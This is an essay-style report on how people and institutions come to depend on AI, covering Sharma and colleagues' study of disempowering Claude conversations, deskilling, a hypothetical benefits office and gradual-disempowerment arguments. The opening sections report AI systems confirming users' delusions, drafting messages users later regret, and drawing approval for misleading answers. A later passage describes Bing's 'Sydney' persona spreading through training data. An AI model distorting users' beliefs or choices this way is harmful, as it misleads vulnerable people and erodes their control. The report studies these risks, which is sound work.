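In the largest study of deference in real use, published in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI system might tell her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting economic growth above nature, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

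Disempowerment in this sense differs from dependence, since one bad answer from a system a person never uses again could disempower them. The study is still useful for understanding dependence because it shows how people hand over judgement and how they rate the conversations in which they do.

Sharma and colleagues mainly measured *potential*, or whether a conversation could lead to one of these distortions, because transcripts rarely show what a user truly values or did next. An AI model rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. In validation tests, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient, because a rating of severe counts as agreement when the human chose moderate, and the researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

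Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical case, the system confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agents were persecuting him. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was even rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, but this describes the user's state, not an effect of the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

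Rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use. Some people asked what to say to a partner or a date, sent the system's words nearly unchanged and came back for the next message. Users often asked for a verdict or a script themselves, and they seldom disputed what they got.

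The study found far less evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the system had written and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, because people who never notice a false belief, or who regret a message later, do not usually come back to report it. But the figures also rest on an AI model's reading of single conversations, without interviews or any way to find out what happened afterwards, so they do not show how many people were harmed.

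Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. They rated conversations below average when there were signs that they had acted or judged against their own values. People seem to object when they regret something, but not when they have been misled without knowing it.

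This pattern of approval would give Oberman's imagined system its incentive, but it does not show that real training acts on it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, such as those that take over people's judgement. Selecting answers by the model's scores did not much change how common such replies were.

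The potential for disempowerment also seems to have grown. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. More conversations concerned personal topics, but the rate also rose within those topics. The timing roughly matches the release of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but a release alone would not explain an increase that took months. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or, as models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings to complain about them, so personal conversations made up more of the sample. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

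The study also cannot test whether deference leads to more deference, because it looked at each conversation separately. It did find more potential for disempowerment in conversations where people said they could hardly function without the system. This may be because heavy reliance leads people to hand over their judgement, or because people who already distrust their judgement rely more heavily on the system.

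### Emotional attachment

Emotional dependence is attachment to a chatbot strong enough to displace human relationships or to cause distress when the chatbot is unavailable. A chatbot is available at any hour, can discuss the same subject repeatedly and requires little in return. Someone who finds this comforting may take more worries to the chatbot and fewer to friends. If those friendships weaken, that person has fewer people to turn to the next time they feel lonely, and the chatbot matters more to them. In Emerson's terms, the goal becomes more important and the alternatives become scarcer.

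*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned participants to a text chatbot or one of two voice versions, and to different kinds of conversation, some personal and some not, so comparisons between these groups can support conclusions about cause. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum. The trial's most worrying result is that those who chose to spend more time with it were lonelier, socialised less with other people and showed more emotional dependence at the end. Heavy use may have isolated them, or people who were already isolated may have chosen to use it more. Since every participant had a chatbot, the trial also cannot show whether people would have been better off without one.

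Newer evidence from Sharma and colleagues shows what strong attachment looks like, but not what causes it. They grouped about 4,150 conversations with moderate or severe signs of attachment. People most often used the system as a substitute therapist, and many others treated it as a romantic partner. Some recorded anniversaries and shared memories in files so that the "partner" would survive from one session to the next. Most of the attachment was to the AI system itself rather than to a character the user had invented. This makes leaving harder, because a person attached to one particular system cannot simply switch to a competitor's.

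In a separate group of conversations with signs of moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter of the users appeared to have no functioning support from other people. Most had some support with gaps that the system filled, and a few had plenty. Using a chatbot could have weakened people's relationships, or they could have turned to it because they already lacked support. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to follow people from before they started using a chatbot, and preferably assign some of them to use it less.

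### Whether the help is worth the loss

One objection is that people accept these losses because they get more in return. Few people regret getting worse at mental arithmetic, and a worker who writes better reports with AI may not care that her unaided writing has declined.

The colonoscopy results allow a rough estimate of how often a clinic must use AI to find at least as many adenomas overall as it did before. Suppose its doctors match those in the Polish study, who found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% when they later worked without it. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI adds that gain to the original rate, the clinic has to use it in at least 43% of examinations. But Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the trials compared AI with doctors whose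 unaided work had already suffered from exposure to it. If the gain is over the reduced rate of 22.4%, the clinic has to use AI in at least 74% of examinations.

Doctors in the Polish clinics found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, a lower rate than before the clinics introduced it. On those figures, no amount of use would have produced a net benefit, although after adjustment the difference could have been due to chance. The Norwegian trial supports the objection better, because its inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the system and showed no clear loss afterwards. Its experienced doctors showed no measurable gain or loss.

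For learners, whether AI help is worthwhile depends on its purpose. The Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot got better marks in practice, but this had little value if they were practising in order to learn. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, participants who used AI understood less and, on average, did not clearly save time. Weaker understanding may not matter to a programmer who will never use the library again, but it will matter to one who has to find errors in AI-written code. The results from the students' hint-giving chatbot and the Codex experiment suggest that people can sometimes benefit from AI help without learning less, if it leaves enough of the work to them.

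Nobody has measured both the benefits and the harms of deferring to AI systems or becoming attached to them. The vast majority of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined showed no severe potential for disempowerment, and many presumably helped people. High ratings show that users liked a conversation at the time, which is some evidence of benefit but poor evidence that the benefit outweighed the harm, since people also approved of conversations that seem to have left them with false beliefs. For someone with nobody else to talk to, a chatbot may be much better than having no conversation at all, even if they become attached to it.

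Even if the objection is right about a person's welfare, she may still be dependent. Oberman's model counts the good a helpful adviser does separately from what the user could still secure if the advice turned bad. With AI, a doctor may find more adenomas each year while becoming less able to work without it. If the system fails, she can ask a colleague to take over, provided the colleague has not also come to rely on it.

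## How organisations and governments lose the ability to do without AI

An organisation can lose the ability to do a task when the people who know how to do it leave, even if no individual loses any skill. Its managers may keep the legal right to overrule an AI system or stop using it long after they have lost any practical means to do either.

### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office has 100 caseworkers who together decide 10,000 claims a month. Each works 150 hours a month, which allows about an hour and a half per claim. The office tries out an AI system that reads each file and drafts a decision for a caseworker to confirm or change. During the pilot, experienced caseworkers compare every draft with their own reading of the file. The drafts are good and claimants get their money sooner, so the office extends the system to all claims.

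An organisation that uses an AI system to work out claims needs fewer people, so it stops hiring and offers redundancy payments, which some of the most experienced caseworkers take. The training course closes because there are no trainees. When the law changes, the supplier updates the system, but nobody updates the manual for working out a claim by hand because staff no longer use it.

Three years after the office adopted the system, 15 caseworkers remain. Each handles 667 drafts a month, which leaves 13.5 minutes for each draft. They confirm 98% of them. The head of the office can still reject any draft or end the contract. But if she ended it, her staff could decide only 1,500 claims a month at their old speed, or 750 if lack of practice had halved that speed. Rebuilding the staff takes 12 months. If the new caseworkers could decide no claims until then, between 102,000 and 111,000 claims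 would be waiting. A staff of 100 caseworkers would only keep up with new claims. Clearing the smaller backlog over the next two years would take about 43 more.

The head has formal authority over the system but little effective control, because she can't use her main power without leaving a great many people unpaid. She might manage to stop using the system with tolerable disruption if she had several years to prepare.

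It is less clear whether the caseworkers still control individual decisions. If 2% of the drafts are wrong and the caseworkers find every error, they are right to confirm the other 98%. If 5% are wrong, they correct at most 200 of the 500 errors each month, and at least 300 wrong decisions go out. To estimate the actual error rate, the office would need people to decide a sample of claims without seeing the drafts, and few of its remaining staff could do that.

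### Human review when the volume grows

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed evidence of how people's checking changes when AI produces more work. It covers 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer merged. The company roughly reached the target ten months later, when it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

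By then the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

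Because the total had tripled, these percentages imply that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality suddenly fell. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier review had caught little, so the company could do without it. But these measures miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Reviewers also did not simply approve AI work without scrutiny. Among changes by the same developer in the same month, those with the AI label took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, after adjusting for size.

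The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending on the tools, so the researchers treat their results as closer to an upper bound than an industry average. The study supports one step in the benefits office example, in which the amount of work grows faster than the amount of review. It shows that the company's engineers were reviewing a smaller share of the code, but not that they had lost the ability to review it.

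Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, predicts that academic publishing will also come to depend on AI, and that in the long run AI will both write and review papers. The prediction rests on a difference in speed, since a single author can now produce more plausible-looking papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a whole reviewing cycle.

Speed does not show how much weight people give an AI system's opinion. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey from the AI research conference AAAI-26, which provided AI reviews of papers alongside human ones. Of the respondents, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8% said one had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper. About half thought the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught.

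This is some reason to doubt that people always defer to automated advice, but it is weak evidence about officials. People do not always notice what has influenced them, and human reviewers at the conference still formed their own opinions. A caseworker, by contrast, starts from a finished draft. She can agree with it in a few seconds, but to disagree she has to work out the claim herself and perhaps explain to a manager why she is slower than her colleagues.

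### A supplier that can withdraw

In August 2026, the code editor Cursor, which lets programmers choose between AI models from several companies, nearly lost OpenAI as a supplier. That month SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that Elon Musk controls, completed its $60 billion purchase of the firm behind Cursor. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor.

OpenAI's reasons mostly concerned Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, rather than anything Cursor had done. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI argued that other Musk companies had broken its terms, so it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to them. It proposed ending Cursor's access on 12 November, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would not provide Cursor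 with future models. According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell responded that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure".

Truell also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) quotes a co-founder of Anthropic, another supplier, promising more computing power for its Claude models in Cursor. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) describes two ways for users to keep OpenAI's models. They could install OpenAI's own coding extension in the editor, or connect Cursor to OpenAI through their own account. The second option meant a separate bill and did not work for autocomplete or background agents.

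The cutoff did not happen. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal keeps OpenAI's models in the editor, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build, and strengthens protections on the use of the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic notes that OpenAI did not explain its change of mind, and passes on speculation that it wanted the revenue before going public.

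On these facts, Cursor relied on OpenAI but probably did not depend on it. The 5% figure measures only use, so the stronger evidence is that customers could choose other models. But without any AI models, Cursor would have had much less to sell. The company that He and colleagues studied also changed suppliers. It introduced Anthropic's Claude Code in mid-2025 and retired Cursor in February 2026, while its use of AI kept growing. Competition between suppliers reduced each company's dependence on any one supplier but not its dependence on AI.

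The benefits office would find a similar notice of 76 days, from 28 August to 12 November, much harder to deal with. If it began hiring on the day it received the notice, it would still be short of staff for about nine and a half months after the cutoff, and at least 80,000 claims would pile up. Another supplier might step in sooner, but the office would have to check that the new system applied the benefit rules correctly, and it has let go most of the people who could do that. Losing expertise therefore makes it harder to change suppliers as well as to return to human work.

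### Why each step makes sense at the time

The benefits office could have become dependent on the system even if everyone there acted sensibly and carefully. The pilot went well. Keeping all 100 caseworkers would have meant paying most of them for work the system was doing, and a finance ministry would have asked why.

Businesses also face pressure from rivals. A firm that keeps spare staff in case its AI system fails has higher costs every month than one that does not. It may win customers during a long outage, but only if it survives the years of higher costs beforehand. Some firms also push their employees to use AI. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which made using AI effectively "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. An engineer at such a firm who wants to stay in practice without AI may have little chance to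 do so.

Armed forces have a similar reason to delegate, since a country that keeps slower human analysis may fear that a rival will act first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American strategy for joint military command that uses AI to analyse information with increasing speed and autonomy, so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's priorities is to include nuclear command and communications.

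Rivals can sometimes agree to hold back, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors had something physical to measure. They could tell a banned missile from an identical-looking permitted one by detecting the neutrons from its warheads. No comparable test exists for harmful behaviour in an AI system, and a promise to keep human analysts in charge could be just as hard to verify.

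Managers can be short-sighted even in an office with no rivals. Suppose the benefits office has a 2% chance each year of losing its AI system for a long period. A manager who stays for three years has a 94% chance of leaving before that happens. If she cuts the reserve staff, she saves money in her own budget immediately, and a later manager will most likely have to deal with any long outage.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that short-sighted policy is the main way governments would lose control to very capable AI. Sahoo imagines a future in which such systems allocate public resources and favour whatever attracts most attention. Each visible crisis takes money and analysts away from long-term work, and the specialists leave. The remaining officials are less able to judge the systems' recommendations, so they delegate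 more, and human capacity shrinks further. Once it falls below some level, rebuilding it costs more than any institution will spend. Elections and budget votes continue throughout, but the systems keep applying values that people gave them years earlier, because nobody can revise them any more.

The early part of this argument fits the benefits office well. The press reports a backlog of claims but not the closure of a training course. Sahoo also points out that safeguards that rely on challenging a system's decisions need the same expertise that delegation erodes. A right of appeal gives a claimant little protection if the only person available to hear the appeal cannot work out the claim without the system.

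The claim that governments would pass a point of no return has much less support. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the critical level within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 if people can contest decisions and important problems are guaranteed some attention. The equations assume that lost capacity leads to more delegation, which reduces capacity further, so the results are not evidence that real governments behave this way. Governments do pay for some capacity that they hope not to use, such as army reserves. Sahoo's remedies include constitutionally protected budgets for prevention and a requirement that people deliberate over the most important decisions. A legislature could adopt these only if it could still look beyond the current crisis, so the argument supports acting early more than it shows that decline is inevitable.

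### Keeping a way back

An organisation can hand over most of a task to AI and still take it back if it keeps enough trained people, has another supplier or method available, and practises switching before it has to. Sienicki and Sienicki note that preparations for recovery have to begin before anything fails.

The benefits office could have stopped cutting staff at 40 caseworkers. If each of them decided 10 claims a month from scratch, without seeing the system's draft, this would take a tenth of their time. Each would then have 240 drafts to review, with nearly 34 minutes per draft instead of 13.5. Deciding claims unaided would keep the caseworkers in practice, and the office could estimate how often the system is wrong by comparing those 400 decisions with the system's drafts. The office would still employ 60 fewer caseworkers than at the start, keeping about 70% of the staff saving.

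If the system disappeared, these 40 people could decide 4,000 claims a month. The office would still fall behind by 6,000 a month, but it could deal first with claimants who had no other income. Over the 12 months it takes to rebuild the staff, the backlog would reach 72,000 claims instead of at least 102,000. A contract that required a year's notice would let the office finish rebuilding before the supplier left. The notice period would not help if the supplier went bankrupt or the system suddenly failed, so the office would also want a second supplier or a version of the software it could run itself.

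The office could test whether any of this worked by switching the system off in one district for a week and checking that the forms are still correct and that staff can open the files without it. If the test went badly, the office could switch the system back on.

There is still little evidence that organisations can return to human work. Neither Cursor nor the company that He and colleagues studied had to try, because both could use other AI models. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial removed AI altogether, and its experienced doctors found polyps about as often afterwards as before. But those doctors had carried out every examination themselves throughout the trial, and their hospitals had not cut staff to 15% of the former number.

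A fallback also needs funding every year. After a decade without a serious failure, the 25 additional caseworkers will look like waste, even if the office could not leave its supplier without them. And the plan assumes that the office can find new recruits and people to train them. If every benefits office in the country lost the same system in the same month, they would all be trying to hire the same few people.

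## Do institutions serve people because they need them?

A mining company that needs a town's workers has a reason to keep the town's water clean, even if its directors care nothing for the people who live there. If machines take over the mine, that reason disappears. Kulveit and colleagues apply this thought to whole societies. In plain words, their six claims are:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
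2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If they come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken, and what they produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively.
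5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift together, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues open with the modest claim that systems like markets and states have always relied on people, and have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs. They accept that markets support human trafficking and that states have turned to genocide. Their argument depends more on the idea that institutions serve people well partly because they need them. If institutions serve people mainly because of law, habit or affection, AI could replace much human work without greatly changing how well institutions serve people.

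### Steering and being needed

Kulveit and colleagues call deliberate steering "explicit" control, as when people vote, boycott companies, go on strike, or buy products that match their values. "Implicit" control works without anyone intending it. For example, a person can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too.

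Some of the ways people deliberately put pressure on institutions depend on their labor being needed. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. A boycott works only if the customers have money, which most people get from their jobs. Voting is the clearest exception, because a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job.

Being needed does not guarantee good treatment. Plantation owners needed their slaves and treated them brutally. In Emerson's theory, being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what the other side wants, and slaveholders used violence to stop slaves from withholding their labor. So need can protect people who are free to refuse, but it can also give the powerful a reason to take that freedom away.

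### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces). They put labour's share of GDP at around 60% and describe it as stable for over a century. On these figures, households buy most of what the economy produces, and workers receive most of the income from producing it.

The figure for consumer spending is about right. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* gives 67.8% for the first quarter of 2024. But this share is a poor measure of how well an economy serves people. The bureau reports that it reached 81.8% in 1932, when the Depression had nearly stopped business investment, and fell below 54% in 1942, when the government was buying weapons.

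Labour's share looks less stable on another measure, which covers US businesses outside farming. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job site, reports that workers received 65% of these businesses' output in the early 1950s and 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026. GDN Online puts the share at 52.9% in the second quarter, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. The decline started decades before current AI, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Consumer spending did not become less important to the economy over the same period, partly because households also get income from capital and from the state. Businesses can therefore keep producing for people even when labour's share falls.

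Economists have to use models to study what would happen if machines could do every job. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks, some of which machines can do and the rest of which only people can do. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can.) The economy needs every task, so a shortage in one holds back the others.

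At first, automation raises wages. Machines produce more of everything else, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks, and once few enough are left, labour is no longer scarce. Output is then

Y = A × (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital, including computers and robots, L is the amount of labour and A is productivity. A worker now adds exactly as much as one unit of capital, so the wage is A and labour's share of income is L / (K + L).

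In one of their illustrations, Korinek and Suh assume ten units of capital, one unit of labour, and tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. With A set to 1, their equations give the following results:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
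| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost sevenfold, then lose about 85% of their peak value as machines take over the next 9% of tasks. Someone looking at wages when machines can do 80% of tasks would have seen them only rise.

The table holds capital fixed, but in reality people would build more machines, which would make the remaining human work scarcer again. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the growth of capital. In their simulation of full automation within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do everything. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of human tasks, and wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year. Wages could rise forever if the supply of hard tasks never ran out and automation was slow enough. A society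 could also help keep labour scarce by reserving some jobs, such as judge or priest, for people.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, agrees about labour's share but is more hopeful about wages. In his model, once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, a worker earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replace her. Suppose it takes one unit of computing power to replace each of 100 workers, and each unit produces one unit of output. With 100 units of computing power, total output is 200 and the workers get half. With 9,900 units, output is 10,000 and they get 1%, though their wages have not changed.

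Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because otherwise they could set up a zone without AI and carry on as they used to. The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model need not contradict this, because they measure the fall from a peak that machines made possible, while Restrepo begins with an economy that has no computing power. In the table above, too, the final wage is no lower than the wage with no automation, but the fall would still be a disaster for people used to the peak.

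The idea of an AI-free zone also assumes that people and machines do not compete for anything else scarce. If both need land, people in the zone have to pay the price set by that competition. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that people would own the land and collect the rent. (He has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.) In Korinek and Suh's model, adding a resource in fixed supply makes wages start falling at a lower level of automation.

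Labour's share would approach zero only after an enormous expansion of computing. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and one human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. If replacing a worker takes as much computing as a brain performs, those computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people.

Workers might also keep a large share of income if customers want certain things because a person makes them. Some audiences will want a human violinist even if a robot plays just as well. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild preference could be enough. In its example, machine-made goods can give people up to ten times as much benefit as human work, but the benefit levels off as people get more of them. If each person has one unit of human work and one of machine-made goods, labour's share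 of spending is about 9%. That share rises to 52% with five units of machine-made goods and 99% with ten.

The essay still concludes that labour's share will probably approach zero. Natural beaches and minerals will also stay scarce, and may take the spending instead. Countries may never feel they have enough weapons, because each needs more than its rivals. Attending a concert by human performers also takes an evening the listener could spend on something far more impressive. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up only 1.1% of US GDP.

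These models support the claim that nearly all income could stop going to workers, but they do not show that the economy would stop serving people. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household represents everyone, owns all the capital and consumes whatever it does not invest, so the economy works entirely for people even when labour's share of income is tiny. Whether a real economy would do the same depends on who owns the machines and whether the owners can control them, and both are settled by assumption in the model.

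### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to mean beliefs, practices, values and art. They treat ideas as competing to spread through the people who hold them, somewhat as genes spread through animals. A recipe catches on because it feeds people well. A harmful ideology can also catch on by appealing to people's vanity or fear, but if it damages its followers badly enough, too few remain to spread it. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have dwindled to a handful. The need for followers makes ideas serve people only weakly, because it limits the harm they can do but still allows a great deal.

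If AI systems write, recommend and repeat ideas, an idea could in principle keep spreading after it had ruined or lost its human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted its outbursts online and newspapers wrote about them, so descriptions of Sydney became part of later models' training text. Models from other companies would then adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting.

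Sydney shows that AI systems can carry a cultural pattern that nobody designed. But people spread much of that pattern themselves because they found Sydney fascinating, and companies now usually modify their models to keep the character from appearing. Human choices therefore still had a large effect on whether it survived.

The claim is more convincing for a culture in which AI systems are the audience as well as the authors. As long as people choose what to listen to, a song that nobody likes will fail, whoever wrote it. But human audiences offer only partial protection, because people can like things that are bad for them. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Harmful ideas were also limited in the past because the communities they damaged lost out to healthier ones, but that process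 was slow, and AI systems can produce and test persuasive material very quickly. Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how much this process has protected people, so it is hard to say how much protection people would lose without it.

### The state

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance helped make states more responsive. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest that investment in education helped South Korea and Taiwan move from autocracy to democracy. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can quietly fail to carry out an order.

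AI could reduce the need for all of these people. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing the use of AI, give a formula for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour. They take it from the economists Korinek and Lockwood:

maximum labour tax revenue as a share of GDP = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε is how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1, the government can raise at most 37.5% of GDP when labour's share is 60%, and about 9% when it is 10%.

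A government could instead tax AI services. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge that final consumers would pay and businesses would not. The state would then need people to spend money, though not to work. But if most of their money came from state benefits, the state would only be taxing back its own payments, and the revenue that supported it would have to come from the AI industry.

Replacing soldiers and police with automated forces could matter more than losing income tax, which a government can try to replace with other revenue. People who face automated security forces can't hope that some of those forces will change sides.

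### Evidence from oil-rich states

Some countries' governments already rely largely on income that their citizens did not earn, usually from oil. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. If governments listen to people partly because they need tax revenue from them, rentier states should listen less.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) by comparing oil exports with democracy scores in 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, allowing for differences such as income. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. Ross found at least tentative support for three explanations. Oil money let governments keep taxes low and spending high, so people had less reason to demand a say in government. It also paid for stronger internal security forces. And growth based on oil did not bring the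 changes in education and jobs that have helped democracy elsewhere.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that comparing countries can mislead, because a country may be autocratic for reasons much older than its oil industry. They instead followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800, to see whether each became more autocratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and in many of their tests greater reliance went with less autocracy.

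In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data. They found that since about 1980 oil had made autocracies less likely to become democracies, but accepted that it may have had no such effect before the 1970s. They argued that foreign companies used to take much of the profit, and that governments in developing countries captured it only after the upheavals of the 1970s. This fits the theory well, because oil can free a government from depending on its taxpayers only if the government gets the money. But the explanation came after the disputed results, so it deserves more caution than a successful prediction would.

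Norway shows that oil money does not have to undermine a democracy. It had been democratic for decades before it struck oil in 1969, and it still is. It saves much of the revenue in a public fund and continues to tax its citizens heavily. But the Norwegian state still needs its people's work and taxes, so its example does not show what happens when a state no longer needs them.

Since about 1980, oil wealth in government hands has probably helped autocracies to last. This tells us less about whether an established democracy would decay if it no longer needed its citizens' labour. But oil has never replaced soldiers and officials, and AI might, so the danger could be greater than the experience of oil-rich states suggests.

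Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent oil money on subsidies, public jobs and free health care for citizens. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies are closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

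Several Gulf states also complicate the link between need and service. Foreigners there do most of the private-sector work and have few rights, while citizens, whose labour the economy needs less, receive the benefits. This is partly because an employer can easily replace any one foreign worker, but citizenship clearly also matters apart from how useful people are.

### Votes, property and people who do not work

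One objection to the argument is that people who lost their wages would still have the vote, and a majority could elect a government to tax the owners of the machines and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues reply that politicians may come to rely on AI advice about which laws to pass and even what the law is, and that the state would have leverage over a public that lived on its payments. The worry about advice is reasonable, since officials who can't judge a recommendation have little real choice about whether to follow it. The worry about payments is less convincing on its own, because pensioners already live on state payments and politicians compete for their votes.

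Enforcement is a harder problem for this objection. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs officials to cooperate and police to clear the streets, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, the result would matter only if somebody could stop the president from commanding them unlawfully. People don't have to be productive to vote, but their votes have had force partly because the state needed human cooperation.

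Others point out that people own the capital. If machines earn nearly all the income, their owners will receive it and can decide what the machines make. This would not help most people directly, because they own little capital and live mainly on wages or benefits. Restrepo suggests that governments could redistribute the gains as a universal income, or treat computing power as a public resource and share the returns widely. Either policy would make people more dependent on the state, which again raises the question of whether their votes would still count.

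Even large owners may not keep their power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), which gives the example of England's landed aristocracy. It entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example fits relative disempowerment better than absolute, since many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations. It also involves people losing power to other people rather than to AI. Unlike a landowner with only fields, a modern investor can protect herself by holding shares across the whole economy, including in the firms that replace the old ones.

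In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would have to own. The main purpose is to make clear who is accountable for what the AI systems do. The human owners would always have formal authority over the company, but not necessarily effective control.

Care for pensioners and children is the most direct challenge to the idea that institutions serve people because they need them. Neither group produces much, yet rich countries spend heavily on both. Need can explain some of this indirectly. Children will work one day, and workers have a reason to support pensions because they expect to grow old. But many countries also provide for people who have severe disabilities from birth and will never work, which shows that institutions can serve people they do not need.

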